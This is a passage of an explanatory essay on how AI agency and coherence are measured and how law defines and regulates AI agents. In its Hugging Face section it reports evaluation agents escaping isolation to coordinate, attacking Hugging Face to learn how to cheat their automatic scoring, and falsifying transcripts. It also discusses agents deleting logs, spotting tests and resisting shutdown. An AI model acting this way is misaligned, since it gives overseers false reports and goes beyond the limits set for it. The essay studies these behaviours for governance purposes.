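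All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Most of the eight models scored clearly below 1, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. The models ranked roughly the same on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a general property of the model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to its full ability. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

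The formula can distinguish between two mice that succeed equally often. The forgetful mouse finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which is the most its memory allows, so its score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. A mouse with a perfect memory that goes the wrong way one time in five scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. MEG gives both mice 0.19 when it is calculated from what they saw. The new formula gives 0/0 for the always-left mouse, which has no memory and so could do no better than chance.

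A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measurement. A bounded-optimal agent might also stop measuring early if every measurement uses limited resources.

Arghal and colleagues found signs of a competing goal when they tested GPT-OSS-20B in simple mazes. The model made more mistakes as the task became harder. On average, 97.3 per cent of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids (7 squares wide) and 78.7 per cent on grids 15 squares wide. The share of optimal moves fell from 100 per cent on open grids to 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

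When the model needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still collected the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. This is weaker evidence, because preferring keys only when routes are equally short does not conflict with reaching the goal.

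After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the probes that recovered a rough map from its internal activity fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, while the accuracy of reading its next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Arghal and colleagues could predict its next five moves at best 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. The model therefore seems to plan ahead to some extent, but there is little evidence that it works out a whole route.

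### Noise, incoherence or goals the tests miss

Some apparent incoherence could be noise. Suppose a model chooses one version of a statement 50 per cent of the time and a better version 55 per cent of the time. In 20 trials of each, the better version will be chosen less often than the other about 32 per cent of the time, even though the model's underlying preferences are in the right order. Noise probably explains only some of the failures on the ladders, because Ajayi and colleagues report that the models usually gave nearly the same answer every time. They acknowledge that errors may also have arisen because neighbouring versions of some statements were too similar for a model to tell apart.

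Helzner proposes measuring how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility instead of classifying the agent as coherent or incoherent. His model uses the same exponential rule as MEG, with α in place of β, so a larger α means the choices follow expected utility more closely. An agent with α = 10 chooses the better of two options 88 per cent of the time when their expected utilities differ by 0.2.

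In simulations, Helzner could estimate α well but could not estimate the agent's beliefs and utilities very precisely. For example, an insurance clerk might investigate a claim because she thinks fraud is likely or because she thinks it would be very costly, and her choice alone does not reveal which. So even when a model's choices fit expected-utility theory well, it may not be possible to infer its utilities from them. When Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changing the randomness of their output had a detectable effect on α in two of four experiments.

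Reordering a list or adding a clearly inferior option can change a model's preference, and noise does not explain why. Buchanan and Foster measured some models' preferences directly from the scores the models gave each answer, before any randomness entered the choice. These effects look like real incoherence, though mostly in how strong a preference is and less in which option the model ranks first.

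The tests could also miss coherence if their questions are about the wrong things. A model whose main goal is to do what its user asks may have no stable view about parrots or recessions, and may make one up when pressed for an answer. This would fit the results of Zhou and Ackerman, in which models responded strongly to instructions and hardly at all to the outcomes they supposedly preferred. But it is easy to defend any theory of a model's goals by adding a goal of following instructions, so researchers would need to test that goal separately, for example by checking whether the model makes consistent trade-offs when two instructions conflict.

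The evidence suggests that large models have preference rankings stable enough to predict many of their choices, so their answers are not simply random. But the rankings shift with the wording of a question, and tests have not shown that they motivate the models' work. Greater capability has not yet given models a single utility function that explains what they do.

### Success on long tasks

A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* asks how models could be becoming less coherent while also succeeding at longer tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. It found that the length of tasks models can complete had grown exponentially at a steady rate. Its test now includes 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14.

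Models have also improved at paid freelance projects.

Progress on longer tasks is compatible with the findings of Hägele and colleagues, because variance can make up a larger share of a model's error while the total error falls. But this progress shows that models can keep their actions directed at one result for a long time. Suppose a task has 500 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that ruins the task unless it is corrected. If the model corrects none of its mistakes, its chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 per cent. If it detects and corrects nine out of ten, its chance of success is 61 per cent. A model can therefore be competent without being consistent at every step, as long as it can detect and correct most of its mistakes.

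Competence of this kind requires some coherence. A model repairing software has to remember what it has changed and avoid undoing its own work. It doesn't need a preference between having a parrot and saving a painting, so its preferences can be incomplete, which is consistent with Thornley's argument against the coherence theorems. The model can also use software tests to find its mistakes, but it has no comparable way to find inconsistencies in its values.

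More open-ended work might require more coherence. An agent that ran a company for a year would have to weigh wages against safety and safety against speed, and it could waste money if it valued them differently every week. Developers could also train models to be coherent. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to a chosen level of risk aversion, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their ladders to provide rewards in training. If developers did train for coherence, a future model's coherence would not be evidence that competence requires it.

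## How law and governance define AI agents now

A language model can send emails, spend money and delete files even when its preferences shift with the wording of a question. Regulators need rules for such systems whether or not anyone has settled what an agent is. They have mostly based these rules on how independently a system works and what it can affect.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system in Article 3(1) as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The system infers from its input, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to produce outputs that can affect the physical or digital world. It may keep learning after its release.

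The EU AI Act doesn't define an agent. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) consider this deliberate, because a definition that names no particular design doesn't need rewriting whenever designs change. The European Commission, in the help desk answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, says that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) are enough to cover agents. It describes its thinking about agents as "only preliminary".

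The EU AI Act requires very little autonomy for a system to count as AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, treat a system as autonomous enough if it generates an output that nobody exactly specified, even if a person has to supply every input. A chatbot that only answers questions therefore qualifies, but a simple thermostat does not, because the definition excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

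The guidelines also exclude some traditional optimisation methods, including linear regression. A program that fits a line by linear regression finds the line with the smallest total squared error, so it optimises one fixed objective perfectly. The Act covers a language model with unstable preferences but not this program, so coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for the Act to apply.

The guidelines define an explicit objective as one that the developer encodes, such as a reward to maximise. An implicit objective is one that people can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, an idea close to Dennett's intentional stance. The guidelines give no method for choosing among the many goals that might fit the same behaviour, but this problem is limited because the definition requires only that there be some objective. The legal consequences depend more on the system's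 "intended purpose", the use for which its provider supplies it. An office assistant's objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work.

Nannini and colleagues list five properties that distinguish agents from other AI systems. An agent that organises a conference would have all of them:

- It breaks the job into smaller tasks and decides their order.
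- It uses outside software, such as a hotel's booking system. Nannini and colleagues call this the critical difference from a language model on its own.
- It carries out intermediate steps without asking for approval each time.
- It changes things outside itself, for example by sending invitations or paying a deposit.
- It checks the results and adjusts its plan if the hotel is full.

Nannini and colleagues argue that the rules that apply to an agent depend on the field in which it works, what it does there and whose rights it affects, and not on these properties alone. For an agent that answers customers' questions, the main requirement under the Act may be transparency, which has applied since August 2026. An agent built on the same model to rank job applicants is a high-risk system, and will face much stricter requirements from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.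 The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider.

Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to start by listing the agent's actions, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

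### The United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, has defined agents several times. Its online glossary entry for "agent" includes a 2004 definition, "a program acting on behalf of a person or organization", and another that covers security software that watches a computer for intruders. A 2025 definition describes programs that take "self-directed actions in service of a larger, externally-specified goal".

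In January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* described an agent system as at least one generative model together with "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools and lets it act. The request covered only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded chatbots not set up to act autonomously, although they count as AI systems in the EU.

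The newest definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST wrote with two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA. It refers to "SI agents" because "super intelligence" is now the federal government's term for AI in general. The guidance defines an SI agent as something that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them by itself "in service of a specified goal".

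The guidance also defines a "control incident", in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits their operator set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. Suppose an agent testing a program also deletes its activity log, which its operator had told it to keep. Investigators can class this as a control incident without deciding whether the agent was hiding something or freeing disk space.

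In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. The announcement from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), does not define an agent. It describes standards that NIST would write for finding agents on a network, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them and revoking their access. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reported that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. NIST would have a year to write the standards. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

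The standards would call for organisations to keep a continuous inventory of all their AI agents, which requires a way to count them. If one program plans a job and hands parts of it to three others, an inventory could list one agent or four. NIST's definition allows a single agent system to contain several sub-agents. Researchers have the same difficulty counting agents in learning systems made of an "actor" and a "critic".

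State law is also unsettled. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes amendments that would replace a bill's definition of "agentic AI" with a different one. California's existing definition of AI closely resembles the EU's: both cover systems that vary in autonomy and have explicit or implicit objectives.

### Acting on someone else's behalf

NIST's 2004 definition reflects a much older legal meaning. In the common law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. A solicitor who negotiates a settlement for a client is the client's agent, and agreements the solicitor makes within the authority the client gave generally bind the client.

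Agency in law is a relationship between an agent and a principal. A woman buying bread for her own lunch is an agent in the philosophical sense but not in the legal one, because she isn't acting for anyone else. The legal test is whether the agent kept to what the principal authorised, and the agent doesn't need consistent preferences about the outcome. The man with two job offers could authorise a recruiter to negotiate both salaries but not to accept either job, and the recruiter could do this properly without knowing which job the man would prefer.

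Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) suggest in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that several principles of agency law are relevant to AI, including those on disclosing information, staying within one's authority, being loyal to the principal and delegating work to others. This is an analogy, because a program is not a legal person and cannot agree to take on duties. Legislators could, however, impose similar duties on the companies that provide agents.

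Senator Warner's office (2026) has drafted a bill, the AI AGENT Act, that borrows one of these principles. It would let people use AI agents for shopping, social media, personal finance and travel booking, and would require the agents to act with a "duty of loyalty" to their users. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) calls these agents "custodial user agents". Loyalty concerns whose interests an agent serves, so a shopping agent that always chose the shop paying its provider the highest commission would be disloyal even if it never exceeded its permissions.

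### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a system's agency on four scales instead of asking whether it is an agent. They do not require an agent to have mental states like a person's. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and their scale for it adapts the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Efficacy is the power to affect an environment. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the system can pursue, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

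| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | acts only as its principal dictates | only observes | no goal | no tasks |
| 1 | does one task alone | minor effects in a simulation | one goal, pursued directly | one task |
| 2 | does several tasks while the principal stands ready to take over | for example, minor effects through people | one goal that takes a complex series of actions | a family of similar tasks |
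| 3 | does most tasks but needs the principal for critical decisions | for example, minor physical effects | a goal split into simple subgoals | several different kinds of task |
| 4 | does everything alone in certain circumstances | for example, substantial physical effects | many subgoals to order and balance | most human cognitive tasks |
| 5 | does everything without oversight | near-complete control of a physical environment | sets its own goals without limit | all human cognitive tasks |

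The efficacy level combines the size of an agent's effects with how it produces them. Minor effects score 1, intermediate effects 2 and comprehensive effects 3. Working through people adds 1, acting physically adds 2, and acting in a simulation adds nothing. Minor physical effects and intermediate effects through people therefore both score 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer this as a rough guide that will need adjusting.

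They used the scales to profile four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chose its moves to maximise its chance of winning, which makes it the closest of the four to an expected-utility maximiser. Yet it scores lowest on every scale except autonomy.

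The two language models in the table are old, but we can also profile a newer kind of system, the coding agent that Nannini and colleagues describe. It takes a task description, writes the code, runs tests, fixes errors and puts the result on a trial server. Its autonomy is 3 if a person makes the critical decisions and 4 if it works alone within set limits. Its goal complexity is 4 because it has to add a feature without breaking others. Its generality is 2 if we consider only its job, or at least 3 if we consider everything the underlying model can do.

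Efficacy is harder to score. An agent in a "mediated" environment affects the world only through people, while one in a "physical" environment acts on tangible objects. A coding agent that deletes a live customer database fits neither description. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude with tools a 3 because it acts mainly through people but can sometimes act more directly. A 4 seems fairer for an agent that can alter live systems, because a deleted database can be as hard to restore as a damaged car.

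Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest measuring the size of an agent's effects by its empowerment, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent with an empowerment of 0 can only observe, and the boundaries between minor, intermediate and comprehensive effects are at 0.33 and 0.67. In the simulated maze with the cheese and the electric shock, the agent starts with 1 bit of empowerment. Dividing this by the maximum, log₂ 3, gives 0.63, so its efficacy is 2 (intermediate). After it visits the cue, its empowerment on the 0 to 1 scale is 1 and its efficacy is 3 (comprehensive). Once it enters an arm of the maze, both fall to 0. A regulator would need a measure that did not change with every move, perhaps the highest value the agent could reach.

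### The user's role

Feng and colleagues, who treat autonomy as separate from agency, define its levels by what is left for the user to do. A person planning a holiday with an AI agent could have any of five roles:

1. Operator: she makes the plans and decisions, and asks the agent to look up flights.
2. Collaborator: she and the agent plan the trip together, and she can take over any part of it.
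3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks for her advice and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent plans the trip and turns to her only when it is stuck or needs permission, for example to pay.
5. Observer: she can watch the agent and stop it, but has no other part in the work.

The same model could work at any of these levels, because the level depends on how developers design the agent and its controls. The two schemes describe some systems very differently. The program that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised all day is at Feng and colleagues' highest level. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, it would score high on autonomy but near the bottom on the others.

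The levels are easy to understand and to build into a product, but a user's official role may not match what she does. If an agent asks for approval 300 times a day and she always clicks "yes", she is acting as an observer even though the product was designed to make her an approver.

### Permissions and purposes

None of these definitions requires a system to have coherent preferences or to maintain itself. Most describe what a system may do, how much it can affect and how closely someone supervises it.

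This has a large practical advantage. Inspectors can check which accounts an agent can open and whether it can make a payment without approval, and two inspectors who check the same settings should get the same answers. By contrast, the verdict on the always-left mouse depended on which goals we considered. A limit on payments also works the same way whether an agent would overspend because of a wrong goal or a random mistake.

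But these definitions reveal little about what a system is trying to achieve. Article 3(1) requires only that a system have some objective, and NIST requires only that someone has specified a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure how complex a goal is, so a plan to defraud a pensioner and a plan to protect her savings could get the same score. NIST lists models that "pursue misaligned objectives" among the security risks in its request for information, but its definition doesn't help to identify such models.

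The definitions can also be wrong about where goals come from. Nannini and colleagues dismiss as science fiction the idea of a system that changes its own goals without outside control. Three months after their paper, hundreds of AI agents adopted another agent's goal of hacking Hugging Face. Arguably, this was only a new means to their existing goals, but a definition that mentions only a "specified goal" does not settle which goal counts.

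An agent's permissions are also an unreliable guide to what it can affect. They show what developers intended the agent to be able to do, but it may find a way round them. A system with almost no permissions can still affect the world by persuading its user to act, which is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 an efficacy of 2 even though it could not act online. NIST's request excluded such chatbots, but the EU's prohibition on harmful manipulation can apply to them whether or not anyone considers them agents.

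## Turning a definition of agency into a rule that can be enforced

An agent's permissions show little about what it is trying to do. Some researchers therefore want regulators to measure agency itself and limit it, as they do with factory emissions.

### What a regulator needs

A measure can be useful in research but fail as a legal test, because companies will have a reason to seek a low score. To work in law, it should have:

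- A fixed frame. The rule must state where the system ends, which decisions count and which goals to test for, since *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that every measurement of agency depends on such choices. The mouse that always turns left went from 1.3 to 62 per cent likely to be an agent when we added one goal.
- An affordable test. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, three investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A regulator could not do this for every product.
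- Stability under harmless redescription. When Arghal and colleagues swapped the start and the goal in their mazes, the language model did about equally well. A score that changed would have been measuring the map.
- Resistance to gaming. An agent might recognise a test and behave well until it was over.
- A link to harm. A chess engine pursues victory relentlessly, but nobody needs protection from it.

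### Reading agency from a model's internal activity

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose scoring language-model agents on three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistent an agent's preferences are across tasks. Independent operation is how far it gets without asking for help, and goal persistence is how well it sticks to a goal when its first attempts fail.

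Boddy and Joseph want to read these scores from the model's internal activity, which they expect to be harder to fake than its output. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in that activity, with weights chosen to predict a trait. One probe would measure a trait such as persistence, and a controller would then push the activity in a direction supplied by a second probe until the measurement reached a target between −1 and 1. They call this an "agency slider". An agent that helps run a power grid might have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, so that it finishes its work reliably.

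Regulators could require developers to test agents before release, much as they require crash tests for cars, and set stricter limits in sensitive sectors. Insurers could charge more for systems with high scores, and governments could ban any system above a fixed ceiling. However, Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and acknowledge that their approach needs empirical validation.

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, comes close to a test. Yap trained probes for five traits, including autonomy and persistence, on the open model Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B and ran it through 50 scenarios under 36 conditions. Pushing the model's activity in the autonomy direction cut its requests for the user's help from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised its other uses of tools from 0.30 to 2.10. A push more than 2.5 times as strong stopped all tool use.

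A slider for independent operation therefore seems possible, at least on one model. Yap found no setting that reliably increased persistence, and did not test preference rigidity. All five probes mainly affected the model's tendency to act alone or defer to the user, so separate sliders might not control separate traits. But Yap judged every trait mainly by the same two counts, requests for help and other tool calls, which makes a single tendency easier to find. The scenarios also lasted at most five turns, which is too short to show much persistence.

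The experiment also showed that a probe can predict a trait without controlling it. Yap's probes for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools explained 79.5 and 79.2 per cent of the variation. Pushing the model along the tool-use probe made it use more tools, but pushing it along the risk-taking probe only made it ask for help less often, without taking other actions instead. Linear probes can also miss information. On mazes 11 squares wide, Arghal and colleagues recovered 75.7 per cent of the squares from a model's activity with a small neural network, but only 39.1 per cent with a linear probe.

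### Inspecting code, counting actions and removing a pillar

Inspecting an agent's code takes fewer resources than testing its behaviour. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines the software that connects a language model to its tools and users, without running it. The paper rates five attributes as lower, middle or higher: the actions the agent can take, the environment it works in, how its sub-agents interact, how it involves people, and how well someone can monitor it.

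Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a framework for making agents. Eight got the highest rating for actions because they could run any code, and seven got the highest rating for working without consulting the user. The researchers' agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Actions are arguably the attribute most closely connected to harm. Developers often add their own tools, which makes it hard to tell what an application can do. An application may also consult its user through one sub-agent while several others work unsupervised. Inspecting the code also cannot reveal behaviour that appears only when the agent runs.

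*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own. If experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow 100, and so on. An inspector can count actions without assessing their effects. But an agent can write a program that sends 1,000 emails and run it as one action, so the rule would need a careful definition of an action. The evidence would also build slowly. Three thousand harmless runs would show only that the risk of harm was below about one in 1,000 per run, with 95 per cent confidence.

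Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs three "pillars" of agency to pose the dangers they describe: intelligence, affordances (the actions it can take) and goal-directedness. Each is a matter of degree, and they claim that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their Scientist AI would have no goals and very few possible actions, so that if one safeguard failed, the other would remain. Developers could instead limit a system's intelligence to a narrow field, such as driving.

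This gives regulators three places to intervene, but the boundaries are hard to draw. Bengio and colleagues consider a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By that standard, a program that sorts medical scans counts as goal-directed if its designers artificially give one category twice the weight of another. A complete ban on goal-directedness would therefore prohibit many harmless programs. Users can also restore a missing pillar. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do and have other software carry out the answers. Because the model would pass inspection on its own, a regulator would have to examine the whole arrangement.

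### A draft rule based on MEG

MEG, which measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's decisions, is defined more exactly than any of these scores. Suppose a law banned every system with a MEG above 100 nats.

A thermostat that decides once a minute whether to turn on the heating makes 1,440 decisions a day, so it can score up to 1,440 × ln 2 = 998 nats. An AI agent that makes ten payments a day, each to one of 1,000 accounts, can score at most 10 × ln 1,000 = 69 nats. Based on one day's evidence, the law could ban the thermostat but not the payment agent.

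We can correct this by dividing MEG by its maximum:

normalised MEG = MEG / Σ log n,

where n is the number of options in each decision. The score now runs from 0 to 1, and the mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time gets 0.19/0.69 = 0.28. But its designer could halve the score to 0.14 by making it toss a meaningless coin before each trial, because the coin toss adds to the maximum without adding to MEG. The law should therefore count only decisions that affect something outside the system, such as payments.

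Even after normalising, the score does not track harm. A thermostat that makes the right choice 99 per cent of the time scores 0.92 if all its mistakes are equally serious. A financial agent that repeatedly chooses between an honest investment and a fraudulent one, and picks the fraudulent one 80 per cent of the time, scores only 0.28 for fraud.

Someone also has to choose the candidate goals. Suppose a shopping agent always picks whichever of two shops pays its developer more commission. That shop is cheaper half the time, and the price difference between the two is always the same. The agent scores 0 for finding low prices and 1 for earning commission. Its developer has little reason to test for earning commission, so the regulator would have to add that goal to the list of candidates.

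The list should also include instruction-following. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we may see the full goal-directedness of a system that takes instructions only if the goal we test for refers to the instruction. An assistant that buys shares for half its clients and sells them for the other half can look aimless until we test whether it does what each client asked.

A better rule would combine the score with the stakes of the domain and the system's reach, meaning the most damage it could do before someone stopped it. Safin and Balta (2026) argue in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that people have fewer chances to correct a more autonomous system, so its developers should limit what it can affect to what the model can handle alone.

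Multiplying the score by reach would be simple, but a system that deleted hospital records at random would then get zero. It would be safer to apply the tests in order:

1. Estimate the system's reach. If an agent can make payments of up to £200 and a person checks them after every 50, its reach is £10,000.
2. Compare this with a limit for the domain, such as £1,000 for household shopping, and exempt systems below it.
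3. Require safeguards for every system above the limit, whatever its score.
4. Test those systems for a published list of harmful goals, and block the release of any that scores above, say, 0.1.

With invented figures for reach, this gives more sensible results:

| System | Reach | Highest score for a listed goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home thermostat | £50 of wasted heating | not tested | exempt |
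| Shopping agent that seeks commission | £10,000 | 1 | blocked until its developer fixes it |
| Erratic records assistant | a hospital's records | 0 | allowed only with backups and human approval |

The last test would still be difficult to carry out. To calculate MEG, researchers need records of the agent's behaviour and must also run other decision rules in the same environment. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical for complex systems. They also note that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if their first moves lead them into different situations. A regulator would probably need a standard simulation for each domain, and agents might learn to recognise these simulations.

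### Tests from the other definitions

Some of the other definitions suggest simpler tests. An inspector could offer a purchasing agent a series of swaps and see whether it loses money. This money-pump test directly measures a harm to the user, and the inspector does not need a list of hidden goals to run it. An agent with incomplete preferences could pass by following Thornley's rule, so developers would not have to build expected-utility maximisers.

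The inspector could apply Kenton and colleagues' causal test to the shopping agent by moving the higher commission to the other shop and seeing whether the agent followed it. Drawing on Bratman's work on plans, the inspector could wait until an agent was halfway through a job, tell it to stop, and count how many more actions it took. For a test based on self-maintenance, the inspector could announce a shutdown in a simulation and check whether the agent tried to prevent it. This would reveal behaviour that a regulator needs to know about, though it would not show that the agent had norms of its own.

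Bounded optimality and the long-run standards for reasoners are much less suitable, because an inspector would have to know the best possible program to apply the first and watch a system forever to apply the second.

### Who was the agent in the Hugging Face break-in?

All these tests assume that the inspector knows which system to test. Before the break-in, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had worked out how to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

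One could treat each running copy, or instance, as an agent, since each had its own task and reasoned about whether to join the attack. METR reports that agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned work. But assuming that each instance aimed to pass its own task predicts some instances' behaviour badly. Several took part in experiments that risked making them fail, because the results would help the others.

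The group's shared goal of fooling the scoring system explains these sacrifices better. It also divided up its work. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. From the intentional stance, there is a good case for treating the group as an agent, as we might treat a company. However, its coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, its activity fell sharply when many of the instances stopped running, and a court could not have fined it or ordered it to repair the damage.

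OpenAI's whole system, including its staff and computers, is a third candidate. The company chose the models, launched the agents and ran the software through which they found one another. It also has money and a legal identity. But METR's report gives no reason to think OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, so attributing that goal to the whole system would make its behaviour harder to explain.

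The law could use different units for different purposes. It could set permissions for each instance, require tests of how instances behave in groups, and hold the company responsible for the results. Limits on single instances would not be enough, because 700 agents that could each take 50 actions without supervision could take 35,000 between them. Investigators would also need records that the agents could not alter, because METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the falsifications it saw were small in scale.

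*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity that the law might need. "Thin" identity connects an AI system's action to a responsible person or company. This was easy in this case because OpenAI ran all the agents. "Thick" identity picks out lasting AI agents with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did wrong and deters it.

Arbel and colleagues propose to create thick identity through "A-corps", legal entities that people would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp would hold property, including the computing power its AI systems need, and each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate. Its AI systems would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, and badly managed A-corps would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect the law to help produce coherent agents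 without first having to identify them.

The proposal works better for contracts than for break-ins, because an attack can succeed without a certificate. It also depends on AI systems caring about the resources they could lose. Zhou and Ackerman's experiments give some reason to doubt that they do, because models put in little extra effort when the prize was an outcome they preferred.

### Regulating something else instead

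A customer who loses £5,000 is equally badly off whether an AI agent wanted the money or misread a number. This is a good reason to regulate outcomes rather than agency. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that when self-driving vehicles and similar systems are part of a regulated activity, regulators tend to test and certify them before use, under rules specific to that activity. Such rules can set a maximum rate of accidents without specifying what the vehicle is trying to do.

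Regulators can also control what agents are allowed to do. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that the UK government may want to require explicit human approval for certain types of action. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) examined 22 agent systems already in use and identified six design patterns in their interfaces that regulators could target.

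A third option is to regulate capability. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word fragments in the training data. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments, this gives about 4 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The calculation is easy, but Osogami objects that it leaves out the reasoning a model does after training, which can greatly increase what an agent can do.

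*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the EU AI Act for regulating models and systems as separate technical objects instead of shaping how agents operate in the real world. An agency score for a model would have the same weakness. The paper adds that responsibility for an agent is often spread across several organisations, and that regulators may lack the capacity to monitor agents. Probes and simulations would make any such shortage worse.

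Supporters of measuring agency can reply that the alternatives leave gaps. Liability for outcomes applies only after the harm, which is inadequate if the harm is irreversible or costs more than the company can pay. Permissions work only if agents cannot get around them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another. Capability limits do not distinguish a system that could break into a website from one that is likely to try.

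The law also cannot entirely avoid questions about goals. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that liability in UK law often depends on what someone expected, knew or intended. If an AI agent empties a pensioner's account, a court may have to decide whose intention matters and what evidence would show it.

These replies support tests for particular harmful goals more than a general ceiling on agency. OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as "highly persistent", so a high persistence score might have been a warning. But an agent repairing a hospital's software also has to persist when its first attempt fails. A ceiling low enough to stop the attackers might also stop the repair, while a test for tampering with scores or records could tell the two apart.
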